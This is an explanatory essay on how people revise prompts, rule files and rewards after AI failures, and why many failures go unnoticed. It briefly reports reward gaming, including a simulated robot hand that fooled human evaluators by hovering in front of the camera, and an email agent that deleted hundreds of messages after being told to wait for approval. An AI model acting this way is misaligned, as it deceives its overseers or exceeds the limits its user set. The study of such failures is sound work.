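# How people revise their instructions after watching an AI get it wrong

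## The revision loop and the errors it can meet

People rarely get what they want from their first instruction to an AI system. They run the system, look at what it did, change the instruction and run it again. This cycle is the revision loop. An office worker does this when rewording a request to a chatbot, a programmer when adding a line to a coding tool's standing rules, and a robotics researcher when adjusting the score a robot is trained to increase.

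*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), a study of prompt-based interfaces such as ChatGPT, gives three reasons why first attempts tend to fall short. People do not know what the system can do, how to phrase what they need, or what output to expect and how to judge it. Running the system helps with all three. But people have to judge the output to decide what to change, and much of the trouble with the loop arises because they are still unsure how to judge it.

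In a simple invented example of the cycle, a woman asks an AI assistant to tidy her inbox by archiving newsletters and anything older than thirty days that she has not starred. The assistant archives two hundred messages, and the inbox looks much better. A week later, while searching the archive for a train ticket, she finds an electricity bill that is now overdue. She adds the instruction "never archive bills", runs the assistant again, sees that the bill stays in the inbox, and considers the problem solved.

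It may not be. Her original instruction made no exception for bills or anything else important, and the assistant did as she asked. It would have treated a letter about an expiring passport the same way, and the new line doesn't cover that letter.

### Prompts, rule files, examples and rewards

A specification is everything a person supplies to say what they want. The woman with the inbox supplied a prompt, the text someone types to a language model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe how developers usually start with a minimal prompt, watch for unexpected behaviour, and add instructions. They also point out that an ordinary chatbot user needs only one satisfactory answer, whereas a developer's prompt has to work in situations nobody has seen yet. The woman is closer to the developer, since her instruction will run on mail that has not arrived.

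People have long done the kind of work she is doing. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines a program as "a collection of specifications" that a computing device can carry out on inputs that vary between runs. It counts email users who set up sorting rules among the people who write programs.

A rule file is a persistent specification that a coding tool loads at the start of each session, so the programmer doesn't have to repeat instructions like "use this library" or "never touch that folder". Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 practitioners. About 78% of those surveyed said they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. But across 1,540 rule changes in the projects' histories, the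 most common motives were adding new context (29%) and enriching what was already there (27%). The two findings may be compatible, because people can record a new rule without mentioning the failure that prompted it, but the survey alone would overstate how much of the editing is visibly corrective. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of such files, found that they grow through frequent small additions and risk becoming "unstructured append-only logs".

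A person can also specify by example. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, a research system that sorts email into categories such as work and personal. With ordinary labelling, a user can only mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal. EluciDebug also shows the words that influence each decision and lets the user raise or lower their weights. The user chooses which mistakes to correct, and the process stops only when the user is happy with the result.

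The most mathematical kind of specification is the reward function, a formula that scores an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise that score. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions with little step-by-step direction.) *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The formula rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Adding those conditions is like adding "never archive bills". In both cases, someone sees an unwanted result that the specification allowed and writes a clause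 to exclude it.

Specifications differ in how much they help someone check the result. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on engineering with language models, separates a statement of what to do from the information needed to verify that it was done. "Buy one gallon of milk" supplies both, because anyone can look in the fridge. "Tidy my inbox" includes very little of the information needed for verification. An inbox with a bill mistakenly removed looks as tidy as one with the bill still there, so the owner has to judge the result by eye.

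### Where the fault lies, and whether anyone sees it

A specification error occurs when the specification requires or permits something the person does not want. The flipped block is a clear example. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". An execution error occurs when the system fails to follow an adequate specification. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing documents with language models, similarly distinguishes a "gulf of specification" from a "gulf of generalization". The gulf of generalization remains even when the instructions capture the user's intent perfectly, because a model may still make mistakes on a long document or a complicated request.

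The invented inbox has a real counterpart, though the error there seems to have been in execution rather than specification. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses the earlier part of a session to free up working memory, and that the compressed version had lost her instruction. The specification may also have been partly at fault, because Yue had previously deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's rule files and said she might have missed something.

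Yue saw the deletions as they happened. A failure is visible if the person notices it in what they look at, and hidden if they miss it. Records of conversations can only approximate this distinction, because they contain what people typed and not what they noticed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the roughly 62,600 that contained a failure, 79% were "invisible", meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as pushback (a message correcting, rejecting or reporting a fault in what the AI did). But this definition also includes users who spot a bad answer and close the window, and the most common pattern they found was an abrupt, unexplained exit. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. The 79% is therefore a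 poor estimate of how many failures users miss. Two of their other patterns come closer to hidden failures. In the "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to something the user did not mean, and in the "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer because the AI sounds sure.

| | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The thirty-day rule archives an unpaid bill, and the owner comes across it. | A loosely worded request gets a plausible answer to a different question, and the user does not notice: a silent mismatch. |
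| Execution error | Yue's agent deletes mail after an instruction to wait, and Yue watches it happen. | A chatbot answers a clear question wrongly, and the user believes it: a confidence trap. |

Changing the instruction is the natural fix for a specification error that someone has seen, but it is much less clearly the right fix for an execution error. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote itself a "hard rule" to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting, which Yue had already told it to do. The rule might help if the agent reloads its memory file after each compaction, but the gain would then come from where the rule is stored, not its content. A setting that blocked deletion without a confirming click would not depend on the agent's memory.

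One person's records give some idea of how often a failure leads to new wording. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures by coding agents working on a personal repository, nearly all within six weeks. He responded to 23 by adding or editing a written rule and to 38 with executable code, such as a check that rejects a faulty change. For the other 57, he only corrected the damaged document or record. When he replayed some of the failures, a written rule about time estimates did not change an older model's habit of overestimating. The replays were very small tests, with three runs per condition on a single repository.

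Yang and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19% as they added requirements to a prompt, partly because models struggle to follow many at once. A person who responds to every execution error by adding an instruction may therefore make further errors more likely.

New wording might fix a hidden failure, but nobody has a reason to write it. Some specification errors cause no failure at all for a while. Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that left out requirements people considered important, and in 41.1% of cases the models still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. But a model may stop meeting unstated requirements when its developers update it. Large drops in performance after updates were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

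### Two ways of staying hidden

A person can overlook a failure because it does not occur in the cases they inspected, or because it does occur there but they cannot recognize it. Yang and colleagues give examples of both from a travel-advice application. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests only domestic trips will not notice that the reminder is missing. A suggestion of a dangerous activity may be too rare to appear in a handful of trials. But when an itinerary places sights too far apart, a reader who does not know the city will not see the problem even when reading the itinerary.

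Krakovna and colleagues describe a purer case of a failure that nobody could perceive, even while watching it. Human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object, and those judgements trained the agent. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

Rare errors and errors that are hard to recognise need different remedies. If a fraction *p* of results are wrong, and a person who looks at a wrong result recognises it with probability *d*, then inspecting *n* results at random gives a 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ chance of catching at least one failure. Suppose the inbox assistant wrongly archives one message in 200 and its owner recognises every mistake she sees, so *d* is 1. Checking 20 messages gives her about a 10% chance of finding a mistake, and checking 600 gives her about 95%. If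 *d* is zero, as it nearly was for the evaluators with their single camera, the chance is zero for any number of checks. More footage from the same angle would not have helped the evaluators, but a second camera probably would have, just as a map would help with the itinerary.

More looking helps only if the failure can occur where the person looks. Yue's routine had worked for weeks on what Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, calls a small "toy" email list. If her diagnosis is right, a small inbox could never have triggered the compaction, so *p* was zero in that setting, and another month of successful trials would have made her more confident without teaching her anything new.

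The failures people see may also be an unrepresentative sample. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the models guessed 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, which a reader can often check at a glance, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which matter only in particular situations. The models therefore did worst on the requirements that a quick round of testing is likely to skip.

### What a correction needs

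The loop removes an error only if someone looks where the failure occurs, notices it, traces it to its cause, and repairs it without doing new damage. The probabilities of these steps multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did (an invented figure), the loop corrects about 41% of failures. If only one failure in ten occurs where anyone looks, the loop corrects at most one in ten, even if every later step always succeeds.

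The woman with the unpaid bill met the first two conditions by luck, because she was looking for a train ticket, but she skipped the third. The assistant may have archived the bill under the thirty-day rule, or it may have mistaken the bill for a newsletter, which would be an execution error. She did not find out which. If the thirty-day rule was the cause, "never archive bills" is an overfitted specification, one that works in the cases tried during revision but fails in others, such as the passport letter. The new line could also cause a regression, where behaviour that worked before a revision fails after it. For example, advertisements headed "cut your energy bills", which the assistant used to clear away, might now stay in the inbox permanently.

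Looking through the archive may also change what she wants. When she sees her old receipts there, she might decide for the first time that those should stay in the inbox too. Criteria drift is this kind of change in a person's standard for good output, caused by looking at outputs. It makes it harder to say what counts as an error in an instruction, because the intention that the instruction is supposed to match can change while the person revises.

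Three research traditions study parts of this chain. Work on prompt logs examines what people typed to AI systems, including their pushback and rewritten requests. Research on end-user debugging, part of a wider field surveyed by Ko and colleagues, studies how people who are not professional programmers find and fix faults in the software they use. Early studies often used spreadsheets. Interactive machine teaching treats the person as the model's teacher, who chooses examples, explains concepts and reviews errors. *Machine Teaching* (Simard and Amershi, 2017) sets out a programme for studying how effective the teacher is, whereas machine learning had concentrated on the learner.

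All three concern whether the loop finds all the errors in an instruction or only those that show up in the AI's output.

The revision loop plausibly finds most of the real errors, given time and attention. Ordinary use keeps supplying new cases, and engaged people do seem to catch more. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) covers about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations. The most skilled users ran into failures more often than the least skilled (64% of conversations against 24%) while taking on harder tasks, but 59% of the skilled users' failures were visible, against 12% for the least skilled. Revision also appears to have some effect. Cai and colleagues assessed 160 rule changes and found that project files' average compliance with the rule rose from 49% to 72% after the change.

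It is just as plausible that the loop mostly improves the behavior people already look at. Checking that an AI follows a rule doesn't show which other rules are missing, and even a skilled user has to notice that something is wrong before pushing back. Yang and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that trial and error "exposes only a narrow slice of possible behaviors" and that gaps persist in prompts that seem to work well on every example the developer has inspected. Reward functions can fail in the same way outside the cases their designers tested. The difference matters most to people who oversee agents, since agents do much of their work while nobody is watching. If the loop finds the real errors, a long period without new ones after many corrections is good evidence that the instruction is sound, but if it finds only the visible errors, the remaining failures may be where nobody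 has looked.

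## Noticing that something went wrong

People can't revise their instructions in response to a failure until they notice it, and chat logs alone can't show how often they do. Potts and Sudhof classed 79% of failures as invisible, but these include some that users noticed and didn't mention. Only smaller studies that asked people what they noticed give any idea how many.

### Counting failures in chat logs

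Potts and Sudhof took their 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Language models judged from the transcripts what these people had wanted and whether they got it; nobody asked them. First, three models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of OpenAI's GPT) each tagged every conversation with signs of quality or trouble, such as a factual error or an explicit correction by the user. Then a final model, also a Claude, used the tags to decide whether anything had failed and whether the user had reacted. Potts and Sudhof also used this procedure in their later paper on fluency. The final model found some failure in about 63% of the conversations. Of those, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both.

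The 63% failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the first version of the study, Potts and Sudhof had a single model annotate about 169,000 conversations and counted only those in which the AI had not done what the user asked. By that standard, 18% failed, but 78% of those failures were invisible, almost the same share as under the looser standard. The invisible share therefore seems more stable than the failure rate, although both versions drew on the same collection and treated a user's silence in the same way.

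Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns. In some, the conversation drifts away from the request or goes round in circles, and in others the user leaves. It is hard to say how common each pattern is. Drift was the most common in the first version, where departures made up only 6% of failures, but abrupt departures are the most common in the current version.

Their example of the confidence trap begins with a user asking which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore. When the user asked for figures, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and then 492 for Chicago. The user asked again which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT answered Chicago. The user never said the first answer was wrong, so the failure counts as invisible. But a person who had spotted the contradiction might also ask about Chicago and then repeat the question.

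The silent mismatch is harder for a user to catch, because the answer may be a good one for some other request. In one exchange, a teacher asked ChatGPT for 75 words of directions for whoever was running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. ChatGPT gave generic advice (welcome everyone, do an icebreaker, agree on guidelines) without asking about grade or subject, and it ran over the word limit. The extra length is an execution error that anyone can find by counting the words. The missing detail began as a gap in the request, and a teacher could easily think the answer was just a bit bland and use it anyway.

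That difference affects which errors the revision loop can find. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof had a stronger Claude model reread 1,038 of the failures and judge whether the AI lacked the ability to do the task or handled the exchange badly, for instance by guessing when it should have asked. The model attributed 20% of the visible failures mainly to lack of ability, but only 4% of the silent mismatches. In nearly four-fifths of all the failures, the AI produced an answer where it could have asked for missing information. Lack of ability therefore seems to be more common among failures that users react to, and incomplete requests among those that pass without comment. These results come from one model's reading of old conversations, and about half the visible failures involved both causes. Still, they suggest that specification errors are harder to notice.

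### Newer models

The WildChat conversations are old for this field, so Potts and Sudhof also tested newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% of the sampled exchanges to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

This result corrects their earlier forecast. When the Claude model reread the 1,038 failures, it classified 94% as ones that would probably or definitely persist with a more capable AI. In the later test, better models cut the failure rate by more than three-quarters, though the part of the forecast about visibility held up.

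Failures may become harder to catch as they become rarer. A person who finds a fault in two exchanges out of five learns to read carefully. When one exchange in ten or fewer has a fault, careful reading usually finds nothing, and it would be natural to stop reading so carefully.

### What a user's silence can mean

About 63% of the conversations had only one user message. The user wrote it before seeing the answer, so the log could not show a reaction, and any failure was invisible. Potts and Sudhof found that half of the failures in longer conversations were also invisible. For the overall share of invisible failures to be 79%, 58% of all failures must have come from one-message conversations. A service whose users had longer conversations would have a much lower overall share, even if those users were no better at noticing failures.

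The 50% estimate for longer conversations is also biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages at later turns of long conversations contained feedback. Some conversations are long because somebody noticed a fault and kept trying to get it fixed. Leaving out short conversations therefore leaves out many people who missed the fault, or who saw it and gave up.

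In the fluency study, Potts and Sudhof found that about one in six WildChat conversations was a variation on a single prompt for the image generator Midjourney, which had gone viral in 2023. They removed these conversations from most of their analysis. The larger study covers much of the same period, so it probably contains many of them too.

An AI annotator may miss a failure that depends on what the user privately wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real complaints from chat logs and had models rewrite the faulty answer, once with the complaint in view and once without. They selected the cases where only the rewrite made with the complaint fixed the problem, then asked a strong model which rewrite was better. It chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had done the rewriting and in 54%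 when a small one had. When the researchers had planted the faults, it did so in 55% and 81% of cases respectively. The figures for real complaints are uncertain because another model decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check. Even so, they suggest that annotators working from transcripts overlook some failures that would be obvious to the user. Annotators may also flag faults the user would not have minded, so it is unclear whether the 63% is too high or too low.

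### Asking the users

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they were trying to do, how it went and a satisfaction score out of five. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students submitted 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's note or score showed that the goal had not been met.

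By that measure, 23.1% of the conversations failed, although the average satisfaction score was 4.19. Students sent at least one follow-up message in 61.5% of conversations, and 30% of those failed, compared with 12% of single-message conversations. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones 3.1. Ojewale and colleagues interpret a long exchange as a sign of difficulty, which seems mostly right, though a longer exchange also gives the AI more chances to go wrong.

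About nine of the 45 failures involved only a single message, and these are the most useful ones here. In each, the student reported on the form that the answer had fallen short but sent ChatGPT nothing more. All of these failures would be invisible in a log like WildChat.

Longer conversations can also be misleading. One student sent 16 follow-ups, scored the conversation four out of five, and noted that the answers were inaccurate "about 10% of the time". Ojewale and colleagues report that nothing in the transcript marked this as a failure. Another student stopped after a long coding session because continuing was too much work.

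The pilot is small, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1% is weak evidence about chatbots in general. The pilot also misses errors that students didn't notice, because a student who believed a wrong answer would have reported a success. Ojewale and colleagues found only seven factual errors and treat that count as a lower bound.

### Planting the faults

To count hidden failures properly, researchers need to know in advance where they are. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Each person saw three prepared answers, two of which each broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers kept the requirements on the screen next to the answer and told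 people to judge the answer against them.

The conditions made faults easy to notice. Even so, participants who received the answer straight away said afterwards that they had noticed the fault in only 50% of the faulty answers, and they named it in their written requests for changes in 38%. The other half, who first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant, reported noticing somewhat fewer faults and named somewhat fewer in their requests, though these differences could be due to chance. Across both groups, people who said they had noticed a fault still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. The noticing figures may be too high, because the researchers explained each fault before asking whether people had seen it.

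The experiment gives a rough way to estimate how often users notice faults that they don't mention in a chat log. People had noticed about a fifth of the faults they did not name and suspected something was wrong in about another third. They missed the rest, a little under half, completely. If the invisible failures in WildChat divided in the same way, users would have missed between a third and two-thirds of all failures, depending on whether a vague suspicion counts as noticing. It probably shouldn't count when studying revision, because people who only suspected a problem accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, hardly less often than those who noticed nothing. The estimate is loose, because WildChat users had no list of requirements beside them and could leave whenever they liked. It still suggests that users missed a large share of failures, though well below 79%.

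### Why software is different

How readily people notice failures varies a good deal by subject. In the first version of their study, Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common subjects, software development stood out for visible failures, while creative writing and interface design stood out for drift. They suggest that software users are often experts and that their work is easy to verify. When a program crashes, its author knows something is wrong even without seeing why, but a short story can wander from the brief without any such signal.

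The student reports point the same way. Ojewale and colleagues found follow-up messages in 80% of coding conversations and 31% of brainstorming ones, and students reported that 32% of their coding conversations had failed, against about 12% of those on mathematics. Perhaps ChatGPT was simply better at their mathematics. But a student who asks for help with a problem is often badly placed to spot a wrong step in the solution, and no error message appears when a derivation goes astray. (There were only 25 coding conversations and 16 on mathematics.)

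Even programmers say little about the faults they meet. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, over about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. A language model rated about 7% of their messages negative in tone and 1% positive, with most of the rest neutral. The 7% is not a count of noticed failures, because a calm message can still contain a correction. A contented message doesn't show that the code was right either, since, as Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

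Where the work offers no such test, people have to rely on what they already know. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most interviewees said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One spotted errors on topics they had already been researching. Another went by whether the wording seemed odd, which does little to catch mistakes in fluent prose. A student in the MonitrLLM pilot found that ChatGPT had taken some section numbers from an older edition of a text. Someone without the newer edition could have missed every such error.

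People can miss an AI's mistakes even when they have the means to check for them. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted two kinds of mistake in AI answers. Six people noticed that an answer broke a requirement, which they could check by comparing it with the list of requirements. Only one found the factual error, which required comparing the answer with a source.

People also need a reason to check an answer, and they may see less reason to do so after the assistant has asked them clarifying questions. In the main experiment, people who had answered such questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They were also less likely to name a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (23%) than in a part it had not (37%). Clarifying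 questions are a sensible way to fill gaps in a specification, and they did make the answers fit people's preferences better, but people then checked less carefully whether the answers met the original requirements.

A finished-looking product may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact (a finished piece of work) with those in which it did not. When Claude produced an artifact, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal at the outset, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Some may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code, which would not appear in a chat log.

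Skill might make up for some of this. In their fluency study, Potts and Sudhof found that the most fluent users let far fewer failures pass without comment than the least fluent. Part of that gap comes from how fluency was measured. The annotating model judged it from the same transcripts, and passive acceptance of answers was the strongest sign of a low rating, so users who say nothing about a fault are likely to be rated less fluent for that reason. The study's finding about task complexity does not depend on that comparison. Among conversations of similar length and users of similar fluency, failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible.

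## Finding the cause of a failure

The woman who found an electricity bill in her archive could have used its date to work out why it was there. If the bill was ten days old when the assistant archived it, her thirty-day rule did not apply. The assistant had probably mistaken the bill for a newsletter, and could make the same mistake with other mail that looks like one. If the bill was forty days old, her instruction required the assistant to archive it, and any other old letter she cares about could be archived too.

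Most failures offer no such easy clue. Researchers studying end-user debugging examined whether people without training could find and fix the cause of a system's mistake when the system had learned its behaviour from examples and there was no program to read. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, argued that users would have to do this themselves, because nobody else uses the version of an assistant that has adapted to them.

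### One correction, step by step

EluciDebug, the email sorter that shows people the words behind its decisions, came out of this research. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built it on a naive Bayes classifier, which sorts messages by counting words. They tried it on messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier gives each folder a score and picks the higher one:

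score(folder) = Pr(folder) × the product of Pr(word | folder)ᶠ over all the words it recognises

Pr(folder) is the folder's share of the messages the system has learned from, Pr(word | folder) is how common the word is in that folder, and *f* is how many times the word occurs in the new message. Only the words and the folder sizes can affect a prediction, so a complete explanation fits on one screen.

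Suppose a message about a Canadian baseball team goes into the hockey folder. The user opens an explanation that shows the message's recognised words. A word's size shows how strongly it favours one folder over the other, and its colour shows which one. A small chart underneath compares the sizes of the folders. The user sees that "canadian" is large and has the hockey colour.

She then turns to a panel that shows two bars for every word the classifier uses, one for hockey and one for baseball. She drags the hockey bar for "canadian" down to the height of the baseball bar. The system recalculates its predictions for all the messages, greys the background of any that have changed folder, and marks rises and falls in confidence with arrows. If the message still hasn't moved, she can add a word such as "pitcher", and the system shows how many messages contain it as she types. She can undo any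 change that makes things worse.

Dragging a bar changes one term in the formula for how common a word is:

Pr(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F* counts how often the word has occurred in the folder, *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences (normally one), and the sums run over all the recognised words. Suppose the system recognises ten words, which have occurred 100 times in total in the hockey folder, and "puck" has occurred once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 100), or 1.8%. If the user drags the bar up until *p* is 9, the probability becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 100), or 8.5%. For a message that contains "puck" once and no other recognised word, the odds of hockey rise almost fivefold. The system rescales *p* as the user labels more messages, so that new examples do not gradually outweigh the correction.

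Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full system, which explained its predictions, and 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. Everyone started with five sorted messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The people who used the full system labelled far fewer messages (47 on average, against 182) and opened messages about half as often, but their classifiers were better. Their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85, against 0.77 for the others.

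A bad word weight affects every message that contains the word, including messages nobody has opened. Someone who corrects the weight can therefore fix mistakes they have never seen, which is hard to do by looking only at results.

The advantage reversed when Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt everyone's classifiers using all the words in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The people who had only labelled messages now scored 0.94, against 0.87 for those with explanations. The label-only group had supplied almost four times as many labels, though, and it never scored higher when both groups had taken the same number of actions. Knowing the cause saved people a lot of work, but they could also repair the system without knowing the cause if they labelled enough messages.

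### Choosing what to change

EluciDebug starts with only ten words because users of an earlier system, a 2011 prototype, coped badly with mail that contained about 6,000 different words. They could ask why a message was going to one folder, or why it wasn't going to another, and then drag bars in the answer.

Eleven pairs of students, none with a background in computer science, used the prototype for 40 minutes. Each pair imagined sharing a mailbox at the energy company Enron and had 50 real Enron emails to file in five folders. Working in pairs made the students talk, so the researchers could hear where they got stuck. On average, a pair got stuck 29 times and filed 16 emails.

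In 40% of these cases, people could not decide which word or message to change. In another 28%, they could not work out how their changes had led to the current predictions, or what a new change would do to other messages. Only 12% involved trouble deciding which way or how far to move a bar. One pair, looking for a word to adjust, considered "scheduling" but thought it might suit the News folder too, then considered "scientist" but worried that it could be personal. Their worry was reasonable, because any change would affect other messages. Pairs got stuck as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

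An example in the paper shows how an accurate correction can work against the result the user wants. A user notices that a message about computer systems is heading for the Resumes folder, and that the word "please" counts equally towards both folders. She rarely sees "please" in Systems mail, so she lowers the word's bar for Systems, which tells the classifier that messages containing it are less likely to belong there. The message still goes to Resumes, and if it contains "please", her change has made it harder to move to Systems.

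People most often asked for concrete advice on the repair (42% of all requests for information). They wanted to know which words to change, by how much, and what effect the change would have. They asked less often why the system was behaving as it was, although the prototype was built to explain this.

The number of times people got stuck is an imperfect measure of skill. Pairs of women had trouble choosing a word or message about 14 times a session, against nine for pairs of men, but the women also worked with more words in total (106 against 62). They may have got stuck more often partly because they searched more thoroughly, and with only eleven pairs, the difference is uncertain.

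### Does understanding the system help?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The evidence that a more accurate mental model leads to better repairs is weaker than one might expect.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, had 62 people use an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Users named an artist to start a station, then adjusted it by rating songs or giving guidelines such as "prefer garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the service chose songs, including how it measured similarity between artists and where its descriptive words came from. Someone who knows this can see why an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" should steer a station better than "oldies".

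The extra lesson helped people give better answers about how to adjust the service, both on the first day and on the fifth. Using the service taught people little, and neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. But the group without the extra lesson still became more confident in its understanding, going from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about level with the group that had been taught.

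It is less clear whether better understanding leads to better repairs. Neither the extra lesson nor a person's final understanding predicted satisfaction with the playlists. People whose understanding improved most were more likely to think their adjustments had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Its link with satisfaction was even weaker and could be due to chance. Kulesza and colleagues think that better understanding led to better adjustments, but people whose adjustments happened to succeed could also have found it easier to learn how the service works. The researchers doubt this because making more adjustments went with greater improvement only among people who had taken the extra lesson. But the lesson may have helped those people learn from their adjustments.

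The EluciDebug experiment had a more objective outcome because the researchers knew which messages were about hockey. People who had used explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, against 10.4 for the others. Most of the gap came from words that had no obvious connection with a topic but happened to occur in the training messages. These accidental clues are much harder to guess than a word like "hockey", and they are the ones a person most needs to find. Most people in each group got every question about folder size wrong, although those with explanations could see a chart of the folder sizes whenever they looked up the reasons for a prediction.

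Across all 77 people, those who scored higher on the test tended to have more accurate classifiers, though the correlation was modest (0.28). But these people were in two groups with different tools, and the better tool may have raised both test scores and classifier accuracy. The people who had used explanations could also see a list of important words during the test, so their scores partly reflect how well they could read the list. It is fairly clear that people repair a system more efficiently when they can see and change the causes of its behaviour, but it is still uncertain how much of this comes from understanding the system better.

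### True explanations and full ones

An explanation can mislead by saying something false or by leaving something out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated these faults in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with one of four versions of the explanation.

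The recommender chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of rules about features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound explanations showed some of the real trees, while the least sound showed only a single rule about one feature that roughly imitated the result. The most complete explanations also included a flow chart of the whole process.

People who got the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. The researchers had expected a moderate amount of detail to work best, because the fullest version might overwhelm people. People who got sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores, perhaps because they studied the complicated trees closely without seeing how the trees fitted into the process. With four or five people per version, these results are only suggestive.

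The people who saw the one-feature rule gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. They were right to be suspicious, but they couldn't tell what kind of fault they had found, and they also rated the explanation as incomplete when it was complete.

Every participant, whichever version they used, at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. They all had a sheet listing everything it used, but one person who had read it several times still asked whether the computer considered lyrics. A human listener would notice a voice or a lyric, so it is natural to assume that a music recommender does too.

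### Language models

People make similar assumptions about language models, and it is much harder to show them that those assumptions are wrong. A naive Bayes classifier combines a separate contribution from each word, and a user can see and change each one. A language model's answer depends on billions of numbers learned in training, with no comparable list of what each phrase in the prompt contributed, so the user has to guess how the prompt led to the answer.

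In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people try to build a tutorial chatbot using only ordinary-language instructions to GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old. They worked in BotDesigner, a tool that also let them test how their chatbot handled unexpected messages. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. The participants tried ideas as they thought of them, but struggled to make systematic progress.

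Part of the trouble was that people wrote to the model as they would to a person. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview about the study, co-author Qian Yang says people stayed polite and avoided repeating themselves. The researchers told them that repetition helped, and that asking for succinct answers three times made them more likely, but people were still reluctant because it felt impolite. Repetition may do little for newer models. The habit matters for diagnosis because people ruled out a possible fix for being rude when they could have tested it in a few seconds.

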